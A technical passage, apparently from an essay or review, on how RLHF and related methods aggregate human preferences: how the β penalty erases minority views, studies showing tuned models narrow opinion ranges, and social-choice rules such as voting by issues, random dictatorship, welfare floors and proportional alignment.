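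This analysis comes from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the minority's share of answers for minorities of several sizes.

| Share of labels | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
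| 30% | 30% | 15.5% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| 45% | 45% | 40.1% | 11.9% | almost 0 |
| 49% | 49% | 48.0% | 40.1% | 1.8% |

The starting model does little to preserve minority preferences at these settings. For the trained model to give the minority's answer 30% of the time at β = 0.1, the starting model would have to favour that answer by about 2,050 to 1.

If the developer removes the penalty, the best policy gives only the top-scoring answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) named this *preference collapse*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that it most affects groups underrepresented in the preference data.

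The same formula shows why the minority-protection argument is so weak at this stage. With β at one third, it becomes $p^3/(p^3+(1-p)^3)$, the steep response curve under which a strategic majority could get exactly the outcome it wanted. The usual settings of β make the curve much steeper, so a few labels can greatly change the result when opinion is evenly divided. At β = 0.1, raising a group's share of the labels from 45% to 55% raises its share of the answers from 12% to 88%, which gives two groups of similar size a strong reason to compete over who rates more.

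The formula does not reliably predict the outcome for any particular model. Doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving β, so the effect of a β of 0.1 depends on how the developer scales the scores. Real training also only approximates the formula. Researchers would need to measure real models to learn whether they lose minority views to this extent.

### Where the 99% figure comes from

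Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) write in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that models trained with RLHF assign more than 99% probability to majority opinions. They credit a recent study without naming it. The figure appears to come from a paper that Santurkar and colleagues posted in March 2023.

The original finding concerns only one of the nine models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to a survey question. That answer was not necessarily the one most Americans would give. The model's opinions were closest to the most common views among liberals and moderates, and included 99% approval of Joe Biden. A group's opinion could therefore dominate the model without being the majority opinion in the country, as one would expect if both the choice of raters and the sharpening of their preferences mattered.

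Newer models still concentrate their answers, though mostly less than that. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked six models to answer survey questions as a member of a particular group, such as Democrats or people from a given country. It measured how widely each model spread its probability across the options using *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if one option gets all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely. The models averaged 0.32, compared with 0.75 for real members of those groups. On a question with two options, those scores would correspond to splits of about 94–6 and 79–21.

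Scores varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026, scored about 0.50, while GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored about 0.09. A 99–1 split on a two-option question would score 0.08, so the old figure still roughly describes GPT-4.1, though not tuned models in general. The test covered only models whose probabilities are available and did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

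### Models before and after tuning

These results do not show that training caused the narrowing, because they lack a comparison with the same models before tuning. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, made that comparison for three open models, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 US survey. They had each model answer many times in its own words, as a member of the public or of a particular group, and an AI judge matched the replies to the survey's options. The table shows what share of a model's answers would have to change to match the spread of human opinion.

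| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26% | 46% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27% | 43% |

Tuning moved every model further from the spread of human responses. The tuned versions' output was also much more repetitive, even at a high temperature, which makes output more random. In responses on behalf of particular groups, the tuned versions roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while the untuned versions shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

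Post-training includes much more than preference labels, and Grief-Albert and colleagues say it is unknown at which stage the range of answers narrows. Their result is consistent with the β formula, but also with other explanations, such as training on example answers that all came from one kind of writer.

The tuned models still contained information about what people think. When the researchers asked them to estimate the percentages for each option, two of the three did better than their untuned versions. Liu and colleagues likewise found that models described a group's range of opinion much more accurately than they reproduced it. A model may therefore still be able to report a minority's views but no longer reflect them in its behaviour. This is less bad than losing the views entirely, since users can ask for them. But it helps only those who know to ask, and a shared policy affects people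 mostly through its default behaviour.

None of these studies follows the labels of a real minority from the raters to a finished chatbot. They show that tuned models give a narrower range of answers than people do, and the theory gives a good explanation for this. We don't yet know how much of the narrowing comes from β and how much from recruitment or the choice of answers to rate.

### How far below the best average?

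Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a method that ignores minorities may not even do well by people on average. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average value to users and the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average value that was possible.

In the paper's model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. A number γ sets how reliably users pick the answer they value more. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength.) When γ is 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0 about 62% of the time.

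Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority almost always votes for it and the majority only weakly favors the alternatives. The other answers also win half of their comparisons with each other. A's average value is 0.20 and each other answer's is 0.08, but the labels don't show this difference.

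If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

which is about 2.5 when γ is 5. Without a limit on how far training may move the model, RLHF's distortion is at least about γ when γ is large, roughly twice this minimum, and at most the square of the minimum. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with γ. If the developer chooses the compared pairs in an unfortunate way, there is no upper bound at all. DPO has the same problem in this model.

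The exponential case arises when most of the raters' comparisons include an answer that the model will hardly ever give. Suppose nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 0.02% of people value B at 1 and A and C at 0. Let γ be 10. Raters nearly always compare A or B with C. Both lose almost every time, but B wins slightly more often than A because of its few supporters. If the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on training keeps C rare, only A and B are realistic outputs. RLHF favours B, which is worth 0.0002 on average, over A, which is worth 0.1.

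In this case, standard training favors the preferences of a tiny minority over everyone else's, so it does not always follow the majority. The result depends partly on which answers the developer chose to compare.

An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* does better. It looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half of comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the minimum above, regardless of the starting model or which pairs raters compare. These worst-case results concern averages, so a policy with a high average can still give a minority nothing.

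### Is sharpening sometimes the right thing to do?

A model that chose its answers at random, in proportion to the size of each group, might serve nobody well. Suppose 70% of users prefer a blunt chatbot, 30% prefer another style, and users are content only when they get the style they prefer. If the chatbot is always blunt, 70% of users are content. If it is blunt only 70% of the time, the majority is content 70% of the time and the minority 30% of the time, so the average falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Everyone also gets a chatbot whose manner changes from one conversation to the next.

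The case for sharpening is even stronger when raters disagree because some of them are wrong. If 70% correctly identify a safe dose of a medicine, nobody wants the model to recommend an unsafe one 30% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept that giving the majority extra weight can filter out such errors. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and they cite work attributing much of this to chance. Their method lets a developer make answers more or less varied, up to a proportional share for each preference, but it performed best at a setting between that point and ordinary training. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. More varied answers helped on hard problems, where the model had many attempts and needed only one to succeed.

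Sharpening removes errors only if they are random, though. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If careless labels put the wrong answer slightly ahead, training with a small β makes the model give that answer almost every time. The finding also suggests that some dissenting labels may reflect carelessness rather than a minority preference.

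A chatbot could also accommodate a minority's preference without choosing its answer at random. If a user asks about a colleague who takes credit for other people's work, it could offer both a blunt answer and a diplomatic one, or ask which the user would like. Either approach could satisfy both groups in the same conversation. Preference training will produce such answers only if raters see them and they score well.

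Coyne suggests that how to handle disagreement should depend on the kind of question. Reducing it to a single verdict is usually reasonable for matters of fact, or when raters are standing in for the designers. It is inappropriate when the aim is to learn how a community's views are distributed, because the disagreement is then what is being measured. But a developer who uses the same β for every question sharpens answers about medicine and manners to the same degree.

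Where raters have authority of their own, majority rule is a reasonable way to settle disputes. Coyne notes that the case for it is strongest when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote can expect to win others. Like storable votes, voting on many issues does little to help the 30% who want more diplomacy in every conversation.

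## Which aggregation rules could give a minority its share?

Average voting protects a minority because the majority can exaggerate its votes only up to a limit, and because someone then carries out the result. A developer could try to build both features into training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) points out that the developer has choices to make when collecting feedback, combining it and optimising the policy.

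Wojtowicz and colleagues start with how much each person gains or loses from the finished model, then work back to the rules that would produce a given pattern of gains and losses.

### Measuring a model by its effects on people

In their framework, people use a model by sending it *queries*, each of which is a prompt with two possible answers. As before, each person has a list of weights on features such as brevity and warmth. A model with weights $\theta$ has an *impact*, defined as

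$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here $\alpha_z$ is the difference in features between the first and second answers to query $z$, and $\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives the first answer. The average is over the queries that users send. Subtracting ½ means the impact measures how much more of each feature people get than if the model chose between the two answers by coin toss.

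Person $n$, whose own weights are $\theta_n$, gets welfare

$$U_n = \theta_n^{\top}\psi(\theta)$$

which means multiplying each part of the impact by that person's weight on it and adding up the results. Welfare is linear in the impact. If a model behaves like model A half the time and like model B the other half, everyone's welfare is exactly halfway between what A and B would give them.

Suppose users send two kinds of query equally often. The AI can answer the first kind with either a brief, cool answer or a long, warm one, and the second with either a brief, warm answer or a long, cool one. A 70% majority cares only about brevity, and a 30% minority only about warmth.

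| Whom the model follows | Brief answer to first query | Brief answer to second query | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| The minority | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| A randomly chosen person | 70% | 100% | 0.35 | 0.15 |

In the last row, each group gets a part of its best possible welfare equal to its share of the population.

### Voting on one query at a time

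The last row is an example of *voting by issues*. Each person votes for one of the two answers to every query, and a fixed rule turns the votes on that query into the probability of each answer. The rule may differ between queries, but an extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely, and an answer that everyone votes for must have probability 1.

Every rule of this kind is strategyproof, because a person's vote on one query affects only that query, and voting for the worse answer can only make that answer more likely.

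The lie that defeated the minority when people averaged preference vectors has no effect when they vote on answers. The majority claimed to dislike warmth, reporting (0.90, −0.43) instead of (1, 0). Someone with those weights would still choose the brief answer to both queries, so the votes would not change. If the majority claimed to dislike warmth even more, it would have to vote for the long, cool answer to the second query and lose brevity. Voting on answers restores the limits that made average voting work, since nobody can give an answer more than 100% of their vote.

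A developer could also settle each query by majority vote, which is another form of voting by issues, but the minority would then lose every dispute. To give the minority a proportional share, the developer has to make the probability of each answer equal the share of people who voted for it. The developer could weight votes differently by subject, for example by giving a religious community more say over queries about its beliefs, as long as the weights do not depend on how people vote.

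### Following a randomly chosen person

A *random dictatorship* picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. No one gains by lying, because a person's stated preferences matter only if that person is picked, and then they are followed. Drawing a new person for every query gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one person for all queries, and is the same as proportional voting by issues.

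Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can do this, so there is no need to train one for each person and switch between them at random. Every impact that a mixture of models can have is also the impact of a single model, or a limit that single models can approach. The example above is one of the limiting cases. Everyone prefers the brief, warm answer to the second query, so the model should always give it. Finite weights can bring a Bradley–Terry probability to 99.9%, but it approaches 100% only as the weights grow without bound.

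The single model matches the lottery in overall welfare but may not match it on each query. Suppose the groups disagree about two equally common queries, and the answers to the second differ three times as much as those to the first. The lottery sides with the 70% majority 70% of the time on both. A single model with the same overall welfare would side with the majority about 59% of the time on the first query and 74% on the second.

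A random dictatorship can also leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. Suppose the two groups disagree about religion and about recipes, and users ask about both equally often. The minority cares three times as much about religion as about recipes, and the majority cares three times as much about recipes as about religion. If the weaker preference counts as 1 unit, the random dictatorship gives the majority a welfare of 0.4 and the minority −0.4. If the model always followed the minority on religion and the majority on recipes, both groups would get 0.5.

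### When ordinary training gives the same result

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooled RLHF, which ignores who gave each label, can come close to a random dictatorship by itself. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels that favour the first answer to query $z$. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model adjusts the weights $\hat{\theta}$ until

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\hat{\theta})\,\alpha_z\right] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mu_z\,\alpha_z\right]$$

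The left side is the amount of each feature in the model's choices, and the right side is the amount in the raters' choices. When the two match, the model has the same impact as a procedure that picks a rater at random for each query and copies their choice.

Raters who choose somewhat at random can still gain by exaggerating their preferences, which here means choosing more consistently. The paper proves that a rater has no best report, because claiming a stronger preference always helps a little more.

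Once raters always choose the answer they prefer, they cannot exaggerate any further. Training then becomes voting by issues, and it becomes a random dictatorship if each person has the same weight on every query. The minority-protection argument still holds almost entirely, since a 30% minority keeps 30% of the influence even when everyone exaggerates.

The result depends on several conditions:

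- People's preferences must be linear in the features. The researchers tested this by adding squared terms to the features. The more flexible model clearly predicted choices better in only one of four datasets, and treating preferences as linear when they were not would have cost at most 4% of welfare.
- The queries in training must occur as often as they do in use. Developers choose many of the prompts that raters see, while users can ask anything.
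- Nobody's weight may depend on their own reports. This leaves out people who gain influence by rating more often or by choosing what to rate.
- The developer must not sharpen the fitted probabilities.

The last condition does not hold at the usual settings of β. In the brevity and warmth example, those settings would cut the minority's welfare from 0.15 to nearly zero.

Sharpening also restores the incentive to lie. In the earlier case with three answers, half of the majority pretended to prefer the diplomatic answer to the balanced one, which made the blunt answer score highest. That helps the majority only if the model gives the top-scoring answer every time. Without sharpening, a model that matched a random labeler's choices between pairs of answers would give the blunt answer no more often than before. It would give the diplomatic answer more often and the balanced one less often, which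 the majority does not want.

### What the rules would do to real people

The researchers calculated how several rules would have affected people in their four datasets. The 2,387 annotators who judged chatbot answers came from Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected. The calculations used the queries that people had judged and did not involve training a chatbot. The table compares a random dictatorship with the policy that gives the highest average welfare.

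| Choices about | Average lead of the more popular option | Average welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

A random dictatorship lost more average welfare when people disagreed more, because it followed the less popular choice more often. If every query about chatbots had split people 80 to 20 and everyone had cared equally, the loss would have been 40%. Real splits vary, and following a random person loses little welfare when nearly everyone agrees.

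These percentages depend on how well the fitted weights describe people. The weights correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices between chatbot answers, but only 60.1% for trolley problems, where guessing would get half right.

In the Community Alignment data, some people had negative welfare under the policy with the highest average welfare, as did some under pooled RLHF and some under the random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues call these people harmed, meaning that they would have been better off if the model had chosen between the two answers by coin toss.

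A coin toss is a generous baseline for a minority because it gives any group half of all disputes, regardless of size. Under a random dictatorship, a 30% minority that disagreed with everyone else about every query would win 30% of disputes, exactly its share, but would still count as harmed because 30% is less than half. Proportional influence therefore does not ensure that everyone gains, although at high levels of consistency, welfare differed less between people under the random dictatorship than under the other two rules.

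### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum

A *welfare floor* addresses this directly. The developer looks for the policy with the highest average welfare among those that give each person $n$ at least some minimum $b_n$:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \sum_n w_n\,\theta_n^{\top}\psi \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta_n^{\top}\psi \ge b_n \text{ for every } n$$

Here $w_n$ is the weight of person $n$ in the average. The solution is the same as if the developer had given extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor and then maximised the new average.

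In the Community Alignment data, floors removed the harm they were meant to remove, but higher floors lowered average welfare more. Most of this loss came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet, because the baseline was generous. With a floor of zero, one person who disagreed with everyone about everything could force the model to choose at random on every query.

Lower floors sacrifice less total welfare. The developer could let each person lose up to 5% of the most they could gain, or set each floor at the welfare that person would get from a random dictatorship. With the second kind of floor, the model could adopt the compromise on religion and recipes, since both groups prefer it to a random dictatorship. Under another version, people would have to accept a personal loss if the gain to society is large enough.

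*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) considers a similar guarantee, a lottery that every stakeholder finds acceptable, and examines how many questions a developer would need to ask people to find one. This questioning could serve as a test before release.

Floors do not preserve the incentive to tell the truth. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not prove that they do, and a small example shows why they don't. Suppose the minority now cares equally about religion and recipes, the majority still cares three times as much about recipes, and everyone has a floor of zero. With honest reports, the model follows the minority on religion and the majority on recipes. The minority's welfare is exactly 0, and the majority's is 0.5.

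One member of the minority then falsely claims to care twice as much about recipes as about religion. This puts the member's reported welfare below the floor, so the model must follow the minority's preference on a quarter of recipe queries to bring it back up. The member's true welfare rises from 0 to 0.125, and the majority's falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

Under a random dictatorship, a person's influence is limited to their own weight, but here one person's lie changed the policy for everyone. A developer could reduce this danger by setting floors for groups and estimating their preferences from independent surveys. Whoever chose the groups and floors would have a great deal of power. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this and add that pooled RLHF already gives similar power to whoever selects the raters.

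### Estimating shares from pooled comparisons

A real chatbot can choose among many answers, not just two, and pooled comparisons then contain too little information for a random dictatorship. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show this with two populations that would produce identical labels:

| Ranking, from best to worst | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
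| Blunt, balanced, diplomatic | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Balanced, blunt, diplomatic | 1/3 | – |
| Diplomatic, blunt, balanced | 1/3 | – |
| Diplomatic, balanced, blunt | – | 1/3 |

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer the blunt answer to the balanced one, two-thirds prefer blunt to diplomatic, and two-thirds prefer balanced to diplomatic. A random dictatorship would give each answer a third of the time in the first population, but would never give the balanced answer in the second. A developer who has only the pooled labels cannot tell which population produced them.

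Kim and colleagues instead estimate the largest share of people who could have each answer as their favourite. Anyone whose favourite is answer $y_i$ prefers it to every other answer, so their share cannot exceed the answer's worst result in any comparison:

$$u_i = \min_{y \ne y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

Here $P(y_i \succ y)$ is the share of people who prefer $y_i$ to $y$. The model then gives each answer in proportion to this limit:

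$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For the two populations above, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the model gives the blunt answer half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Neither population gets an exactly proportional result, but every group in both gets at least 75% of its share. In general, each group is guaranteed its share divided by the sum of the limits.

The method meets four conditions, or *axioms*. Two are standard in voting theory. Moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes it less likely (*monotonicity*), and if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model gives the preferred one at least as often (*Pareto efficiency*). The other two are new:

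- *Population-proportional alignment* requires that every group with a common favourite gets at least some positive fraction of its share.
- *Population-bounded manipulability* limits how often a group can make the model give its favourite by misreporting, with a limit that depends on the group's size.

RLHF that always gives the top-scoring answer meets only the two standard axioms of the four. Nash learning from human feedback meets only Pareto efficiency. A random dictatorship meets all four, but the developer would need to know people's favourites.

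In the earlier example with 100 raters, 60 liked the blunt answer best and 40 the balanced one. The limits are 0.6 for the blunt answer, 0.4 for the balanced one and 0 for the diplomatic one, so the model gives the first two in exactly those proportions. The majority won the Borda count by pretending to prefer the diplomatic answer to the balanced one. If half of the majority does the same under this rule, the blunt answer drops from 60% to 46%.

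Other lies can still pay, so the method is not strategyproof. In the first population above, people who like the balanced answer best could claim to prefer the diplomatic answer to the blunt one. This lowers the limit for the blunt answer to 1/3, and the balanced answer rises from 25% to 33%. Kim and colleagues prove that groups never gain by lying about their favourite, only about the answers they like less. A group with a share $w$ can raise its favourite to at most

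$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \le \frac{1+w}{2}$$

where $u$ is the limit for that answer. For a 30% minority, the right-hand side is 65%, which is a weak guarantee. If $u$ is 0.4, however, the minority can reach only 36%.

The guarantee of proportional influence also weakens as the number of answers grows. With $M$ answers, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always ensure each group more than $2/M$ of its share. This is a serious problem for language models, which can phrase the same answer in very many ways.

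Suppose 60% of people like blunt answers and 40% like diplomatic ones, and the model can write ten blunt answers that people find equally good. Each wins half of its comparisons with the other nine, so each has a limit of 0.5. These limits add up to 5, compared with 0.4 for a single diplomatic answer. The diplomatic answer's probability falls to about 7%, although nobody's preferences have changed. To prevent this, a developer would have to group similar answers before applying the rule, and the choice of groups would affect the shares.

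### How close the method came to proportional shares

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured proportionality by taking the worst-served group and dividing the probability of choosing its favourite film by the group's share of the population. Their method scored 0.49, while RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0 because they gave some groups' favourite films no chance of being chosen.

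The new method's proportional choices were less popular. People preferred them to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. Developers can adjust a setting to move gradually towards the majority's favourite, but this reduces proportionality. Manipulation by one group raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new method, which was set for this test to lean slightly towards popular films.

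The results with language models were less encouraging. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on simulated comparisons. In one test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. The worst-served group got only 9% of its share, which was still more than under DPO, where it got practically nothing.

Two further tests used 52,000 prompts and two groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. Both results fell short of the perfectly proportional shares that the theory predicts when there are only two kinds of answer. When the groups differed over whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, the worst-served group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under DPO. When they differed over friendliness, it got 50%, compared with 38% under DPO.

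The researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge which group each answer suited, which they say added noise, and they regard measuring proportionality in language models as an open problem. Even so, the gap between the prediction and the results suggests that a rule can be proportional in theory but lose much of its effect in training.

### Could everyone have their own model?

If people had separate models, they would not need to share one policy. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training for an average user serves almost nobody well. She thinks personalisation would help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, and cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones.

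Developers could adapt one common model to each user instead of training a complete model for each. They could put the user's preferences in the prompt or add a small set of adjustable parameters, called an adapter. Gârbacea points to a system that can serve thousands of adapters from one graphics processor.

Giving each user a model shaped by their own ratings would help the minority that wants diplomacy in every conversation, which storable votes could not do. It would also largely remove the reason to exaggerate, because no one else's ratings would affect that user's model.

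The minority's gain could last through repeated training. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how people and language models keep influencing each other. Personal language models can stay different if each person's own feedback carries some weight in every update, but they all converge on the same behaviour if it carries none.

Personalisation works less well when one user's output affects other people. Someone who asks for advice about a colleague may reasonably get it as bluntly as they like, but if they ask the chatbot to write to the colleague, the bluntness affects the colleague too. Gârbacea accepts this limit and would personalise style, tone and level of detail, while keeping factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm others the same for everyone. She would allow personalisation on value-laden subjects only with safeguards.

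Someone has to set these boundaries for all users. Gârbacea proposes transparent deliberation and processes that people can contest, which brings back the problem of collective choice, though over a narrower set of questions. Minorities may care a great deal about those questions. A religious group, for example, might care more about how other people's chatbots describe its beliefs than about how its own chatbots do.

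Personal models also create risks that a shared policy does not. They could show users only views those users already hold, or use detailed knowledge of users to manipulate them. New users and those who never give feedback would get the default behaviour, so its design would still matter.

### How the rules would fare in training

Raters' ignorance is least harmful under voting by issues. Honesty is best whatever others do, so people do not need to predict other votes. In one version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that the developer must announce in advance each person's chance of being picked. In another, they wrote that people need not know this chance, provided it does not depend on their reports, and this follows from the proof. They do not consider misreporting a major problem for chatbots yet, but expect it to become one as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

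Groups that understand the rule still have an advantage under both the method of Kim and colleagues and floors. The advantage is probably greater with floors, because a single well-informed person may be able to move the whole policy.

None of the rules for a shared policy solves the problem of nonlinear generalisation. Voting by issues is strategyproof because each vote affects only one query, but a label that rewards warmth on one subject may increase false agreement on another. A rater could then have a reason to vote against the answer they prefer. Personalised models can have the same side effects, but the user who caused them is more likely to notice and can correct them without outvoting anyone.

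Yes-or-no labels suit a random dictatorship, which uses only the answer each person prefers, but they are a poor basis for floors, which depend on how much people care. A developer who wanted both would have to ask people separately how strong their preferences are, and people could exaggerate.

Repeated training is a particular problem for Kim and colleagues' method. If new comparisons come from a model that has almost stopped writing diplomatic answers, the developer can no longer estimate how many people like them best. Including the same varied set of answers in every round of comparisons would help.

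Loss of minority preferences during optimisation is, in principle, the easiest of the four difficulties to address. A developer could keep β near 1 on questions of taste and sharpen answers only on questions of fact. Kim and colleagues also avoid deliberate sharpening, by training the policy towards target probabilities instead of the highest reward. The advantage of floors is that they describe what the finished model must do for people, so a developer with reliable estimates of what people want could test the model before release and retrain it if a minority fell below its floor.
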